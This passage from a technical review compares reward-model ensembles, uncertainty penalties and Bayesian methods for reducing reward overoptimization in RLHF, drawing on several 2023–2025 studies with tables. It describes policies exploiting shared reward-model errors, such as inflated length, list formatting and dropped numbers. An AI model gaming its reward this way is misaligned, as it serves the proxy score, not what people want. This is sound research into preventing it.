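Plain averaging produced most of the gain under best-of-n sampling but less than half of the gain under PPO. It also failed to prevent overoptimization in the noisy best-of-n test with 44 million parameters, where both cautious methods succeeded. One reason may be that the language model moved toward answers on which the members disagreed. During PPO with noisy labels, the variance between members grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the language model was optimized for the average, but to only about 1.2 times with a penalty.

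The single reward model was not a strong baseline, because it was trained for five epochs and most developers train for one. With so many wrong labels in the data, the extra epochs give each network more chance to fit them. If networks trained from different seeds make different mistakes, averaging them removes some error that stopping earlier might have prevented. However, held-out loss would not necessarily have identified the best stopping point. Among the 44-million-parameter models trained on clean labels, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower loss did.

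Coste and colleagues compared several KL coefficients. With a single reward model and noisy labels, avoiding overoptimization required a coefficient of 0.2, which made the final answers noticeably worse. With either cautious method, 0.01 was enough. Tuning the KL penalty therefore does not fully replace the cautious methods in this setting.

### What plain averaging gained with human labels

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human comparisons and separated variation due to pretraining from variation due to fine-tuning. They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned every copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Their ensembles contain either five fine-tuned versions of a single pretrained copy or one fine-tuned version of each copy.

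The 25 models performed nearly equally well on held-out comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, average accuracy rose from 65.8 percent for the smallest size to 71.4 percent for the largest, and the standard deviation between models of the same size was at most 0.8 points. But two models of the same size that came from different pretrained copies usually disagreed about which of 16 summaries was best. Held-out accuracy is therefore a poor measure of what an ensemble might add, because its members differ mostly on answers found only through optimisation.

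After best-of-n sampling, a larger T5 reward model compared the selected answer with an ordinary one. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the selected answer won, with n = 64 for summaries and n = 32 for assistant replies.

| Task and model size | Single model | Average, shared pretraining | Average, separate pretraining | Separate pretraining, minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
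| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 | 73.1 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 | 84.7 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| Assistant, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 74.8 |
| Assistant, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 | 77.9 |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 | 79.7 |

These results are the clearest evidence for plain averaging in language-model rewards. Averaging adds 1.4 to 2.6 points when the ensemble members share their pretraining, and 2.5 to 5.8 when they don't. Caution lowers the result in five of the six rows, unlike in the experiments with simulated labels.

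The judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the models it judged, so it may have rewarded errors that they all share. As a check, Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on the comparisons, to judge the results for the largest size. Single models were also significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks by this measure.

In reinforcement learning, the gain from averaging reward models depends on the KL coefficient. With the smallest reward models and a coefficient of 0.01, summaries scored −1.78 when the reward came from a single model and −0.82 when it was the average of five separately pretrained ones. With the best coefficient for each, the scores were −0.40 and −0.34. Averaging may have helped at the low coefficient partly by shrinking rewards on which the models disagreed, which has a similar effect to raising the coefficient. With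 the largest reward models, averaging still helped after the coefficient was tuned. On the assistant task, the best scores were 2.32 for a single model, 2.56 for the average with shared pretraining and 2.65 for the average with separate pretraining.

These results support the claim that averaging several runs works better than using one of them, but they don't directly compare a posterior mean with a posterior mode. The single model is one noisy training run, not the minimum of a penalised loss, and the ensemble averages over the noise of training rather than over all rewards that fit the comparisons.

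### Errors that all members share

The same experiments measured how much of an error the members have in common. When one of the largest models chose the best of 64 summaries, it gave the chosen summaries an average score of 2.88. Other models from the same pretrained copy gave them 2.63, and models from different copies gave them 2.35. A random summary scored 0.67 in all three cases. The improvement over a random summary was therefore 2.21 by the selecting model's scores, but only 1.68 by the scores of models with different pretraining. Scoring with models that shared the same pretraining exposed less than half of this 0.53 overestimate.

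Even the separately pretrained models share their architecture, their type of pretraining data and all their human comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues found several bad habits that survived averaging:

- Assistant replies in the form of a list rose from about 8 percent in the human data to roughly half.
- Summaries doubled in length, and the longest passages copied from the original post also doubled.
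- When the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

The length of summaries shows how such an error arises. In the human data, preferred summaries are only slightly longer than rejected ones. All the reward models in the ensemble learn this association and extrapolate it to summaries far longer than any that people compared. The data contain nothing that would contradict this extrapolation or make the models disagree about it. A good posterior would be very uncertain about the reward of such summaries. For an ensemble to reflect that uncertainty, some members would have to lower the reward as length increases past a certain point, and changing the random seed doesn't produce such members.

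The low spread also makes a penalty useless here, because there is little disagreement to subtract. A better prior about length, or comparisons that include very long summaries, would address the problem more directly.

### Gains from caution

Yang and colleagues tested their Laplace approximation in a setting close to that of Coste and colleagues, with a 70-million-parameter reward model, the same type of gold model and up to 12,500 answers per prompt. The gold score of the answers selected with the MAP reward began to fall when the number of answers was large. Subtracting a multiple of the reward's standard deviation or variance gave considerably better results. Since the Laplace reward is centred on the MAP reward, the whole gain comes from penalising uncertainty. A plain ensemble with no penalty also clearly beat the MAP reward.

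They also combine the two methods by applying the Laplace approximation to each ensemble member. To get the variance of the average, they divide the sum of the members' variances by the square of the number of members, which is correct only if the members' errors are independent. For five members with equal variances, this gives a fifth of the variance of one. But a Laplace variance measures the uncertainty left by a limited set of comparisons, and all five members learned from the same set. If their errors were perfectly correlated, averaging would not reduce the variance.

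A more elaborate method appears in Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*. They compare trajectories, which are records of behaviour, and put a Beta(a, b) prior on the probability that a trajectory beats an average one. If every opponent is average, the MAP reward is

log((a + wins) / (b + losses)).

With a uniform prior (a = b = 1) and three wins, the posterior mode of the reward is 1.39 and the posterior mean is 1.83. Using the mode would raise the expected squared error by about 10 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for three wins under a standard normal prior. Xu and colleagues learn a and b from the same comparisons they use in the likelihood, which counts the data twice and makes the posterior too narrow.

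Their policy maximises the average return in the worst cases. In a simulated robot task with a risky region, it averaged −2,215 over the worst tenth of episodes, compared with −2,635 for an otherwise identical policy that maximised the overall average. Its overall average was lower, at −1,896 compared with −1,768. Risk aversion normally lowers the overall average, and this drop has no bearing on which point estimate is better.

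Xu and colleagues also compare a single maximum likelihood reward with a risk-neutral ensemble of five, which does isolate the effect of averaging. The average return was higher with the ensemble in each of three mazes, rising from 30.8 to 40.7, from 63.2 to 64.0 and from 64.2 to 68.6. But with four seeds and standard deviations between 5 and 27, the differences could easily be chance.

TinyLlama 1.1B and Llama 3 8B were fine-tuned on 10,000 safety comparisons, and GPT-4o judged their responses to 280 prompts. The cautious method avoided harmful answers better than ordinary RLHF. Caution should help when safety is the main criterion for judging responses, since a refusal is a low-risk answer to a harmful request.

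### Gains from better comparisons

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) uses a posterior to choose which answers people should compare. It applies the Laplace approximation to about 512 weights in the last layer, few enough to compute the curvature exactly. For each prompt, the algorithm draws rewards from this posterior and picks the answer with the highest draw. The second answer is either another strong one or the one whose chance of losing to the first is most uncertain, and a setting between 0 and 1 balances the two criteria.

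The baseline was ordinary RLHF with two random answers per prompt. Both methods used a 70-million-parameter model, and another reward model served as the annotator. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs.

| Comparisons | Random pairs | Chosen pairs, worst setting | Chosen pairs, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (three runs) | 56.1% | 57.7% | 59.7% |
| 3,500 (one run) | 54.9% | 58.7% | 63.5% |

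All five settings beat the baseline in both experiments, so the advantage does not depend on picking the best one afterwards. But the baseline's accuracy did not improve with 2.5 times as many comparisons, which suggests noise or a badly tuned learning rate, and random pairs are the weakest baseline for a method that selects pairs. In the best setting with 3,500 comparisons, the method also selected the opponent by favoring strong answers, without using the uncertainty of the outcome. Both methods end with a point estimate, so the gain comes from better data.

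The same is true of Agnihotri and colleagues, whose algorithm starts from a set of old comparisons. In each round it draws two reward functions from the posterior, computes the best policy for each and asks a rater which policy's behaviour is better. The theoretical version finally returns the policy for the MAP estimate, while the practical version returns the policy for one perturbed fit. If such a fit were an exact draw from the posterior, its expected squared error would be twice that of the posterior mean, so averaging a few fits at the end looks like an easy improvement.

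Their model assumes that the rater acts on a distorted copy of the true reward weights, with independent normal errors of variance 1/λ², where λ measures how well the rater knows the reward. With more comparisons from this rater, the learner estimates the distorted copy ever more precisely but remains appropriately uncertain about the true weights, which is one advantage over the usual model.

The algorithm reached good policies faster than two earlier methods in two small control problems. The fairer test is against the method that also had access to the old comparisons. The other method had no access because its designers had not specified how to use them. The algorithm also beat the method with access in image generation, with human preferences from the Pick-a-Pic dataset. The tests do not include language models.

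### A reward model that reads examples

Hong and colleagues' reward model takes some example comparisons as input along with each answer and adapts its scores to them without further training. It outputs a utility u and a confidence for each answer. The mean of the Beta distribution is σ(u(A) − u(B)), as in the Bradley–Terry model, and the two confidences determine how narrow the distribution is.

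The loss has two parts. One rewards putting probability on the observed choice, and the other is a KL penalty for moving away from a uniform distribution. If λ is the weight of the penalty, the ideal output for a pair in which A won is

u(A) − u(B) = log(1 + 1/λ).

At λ = 1 this gives a probability of 2/3 for A, which is the Bayesian answer after one win under a uniform prior. Hong and colleagues mostly use λ = 0.1 divided by the number of examples. With eight examples, a single human choice therefore counts as 80 identical ones in the loss, which is an extreme version of a cold posterior. The lead still stops growing at 4.4, so the penalty regularizes each pair.

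On RM-Bench, the new model's accuracy rose from 60.5 percent with one example to 70.8 percent with 64. A conventional Bradley–Terry model reached 70.2 percent and a language model acting as judge reached 70.3 percent, both without examples. The new model's lead over both is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 1.0, and it was given 64 labelled pairs from the same domain of the benchmark. Its main advantage is that it can change its preferences when the examples change.

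In an ablation with the same base model and data, the improvement came almost entirely from the penalty, which pulls the model toward the prior, rather than from the Beta distribution. The measure is the gap between the share of examples with flipped labels and the share of new pairs on which the model follows the flipped preference. With 32 examples, the average gap was 0.26 for a Bradley–Terry loss and 0.25 for the new loss without its penalty. It fell to 0.14 with a constant penalty and to 0.10 with one that weakens as the number of examples grows. None of these variants averages rewards over different weights.

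Hong and colleagues also used their model as the reward for training a small language model in mathematics. The trained model solved 53.8 percent of 500 test problems, compared with 51.4 percent after training on a Bradley–Terry reward and 50.4 percent after training on exact checks of the answers. The 2.4-point gain over the Bradley–Terry reward is about the size of the sampling error for 500 problems, and a stronger penalty gave only 50.2 percent. The reward was utility multiplied by confidence, which is not a posterior mean. Adding a constant to every utility would change the ranking of answers with different confidences, even though comparisons cannot determine that constant.

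### Measured calibration

The ablation's "calibration error" measures whether the model responds in proportion to the mixture of examples, which differs from calibration in the usual sense. If 30 percent of the examples have flipped labels, a learner that assigns each label a 30 percent chance of being flipped should still choose the unflipped preference on every new pair. Its calibration error would then be 0.30, even though its predicted probabilities could be perfectly calibrated. A proportional response is useful for steering the model, but a low error does not show that answers given a 70 percent chance of winning win 70 percent of the time.

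Most evidence on the calibration of ensembles and Laplace reward models is indirect. Yang and colleagues note that earlier work significantly improved the calibration of fine-tuned language models by applying the Laplace approximation to LoRA weights. In their own reward experiments, the penalty grew as n increased, as expected if selection was reaching less familiar answers. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it far from the training data, and RLHF moves the language model away from that data. A reward model could therefore appear well calibrated on held-out pairs of ordinary answers but be badly overconfident after optimisation.

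### Cost, and other uses of the same compute

Fine-tuning and running an ensemble of five models takes about five times as much compute as using one model of the same size. Pretraining each model separately takes far more, although Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained T5 models so that others need not repeat that step. A Laplace approximation needs only one training run, but the full curvature matrix for two million LoRA weights would have over four trillion entries, so the method needs further approximations unless it is limited to the last layer.

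*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tests an ensemble of three linear output layers on one shared network of 1.3 billion parameters, which takes less compute than an ensemble of full models. Over three seeds with PPO, the shared-network ensemble reduced overoptimization compared with a single reward model. The average of three linear layers on the same features is itself a linear layer, so a single layer can compute the averaged reward at scoring time. Averaging therefore cannot correct errors in the shared features. Yang and colleagues describe related work in which ensembles of last layers brought only limited improvements, while ensembles of LoRA weights did about as well as full ones in best-of-n sampling.

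A developer could also spend the extra compute on a single larger model. The T5 results allow a rough comparison, because five models of one size have slightly more parameters in total than one model of the next size. The win rates come from the same best-of-n test as before.

| Task | Five smaller models, shared pretraining | Five smaller models, separate pretraining | One larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
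| Summaries, 5 × 220 million against 770 million | 70.0 | 72.1 | 79.2 |
| Summaries, 5 × 770 million against 3 billion | 81.4 | 85.0 | 85.3 |
| Assistant, 5 × 220 million against 770 million | 74.1 | 75.2 | 75.9 |
| Assistant, 5 × 770 million against 3 billion | 77.6 | 79.2 | 77.9 |

The larger model beat the ensemble with shared pretraining every time, though sometimes by very little. An ensemble with separate pretraining beat the larger model in one case. For a developer who can choose among pretrained models of several sizes, a larger model therefore seems a better first choice than an ensemble. However, these are T5 models from 2023, and the largest has 3 billion parameters. The advantage of size was already smaller for the larger pair of sizes than for the smaller pair, so the comparison might come out differently for reward models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. Someone who already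 uses the largest pretrained model they can afford can still fine-tune it several times to make an ensemble.

The remaining alternative is to collect more comparisons. Coste and colleagues varied the number of comparisons and found that ensembles still improved the final result as the dataset grew. They did not compare the cost of more human labels with the cost of four more models. New labels can correct an error that all members of the ensemble share if they cover the kinds of answers where it occurs, but four more models trained on the old comparisons are unlikely to correct it.
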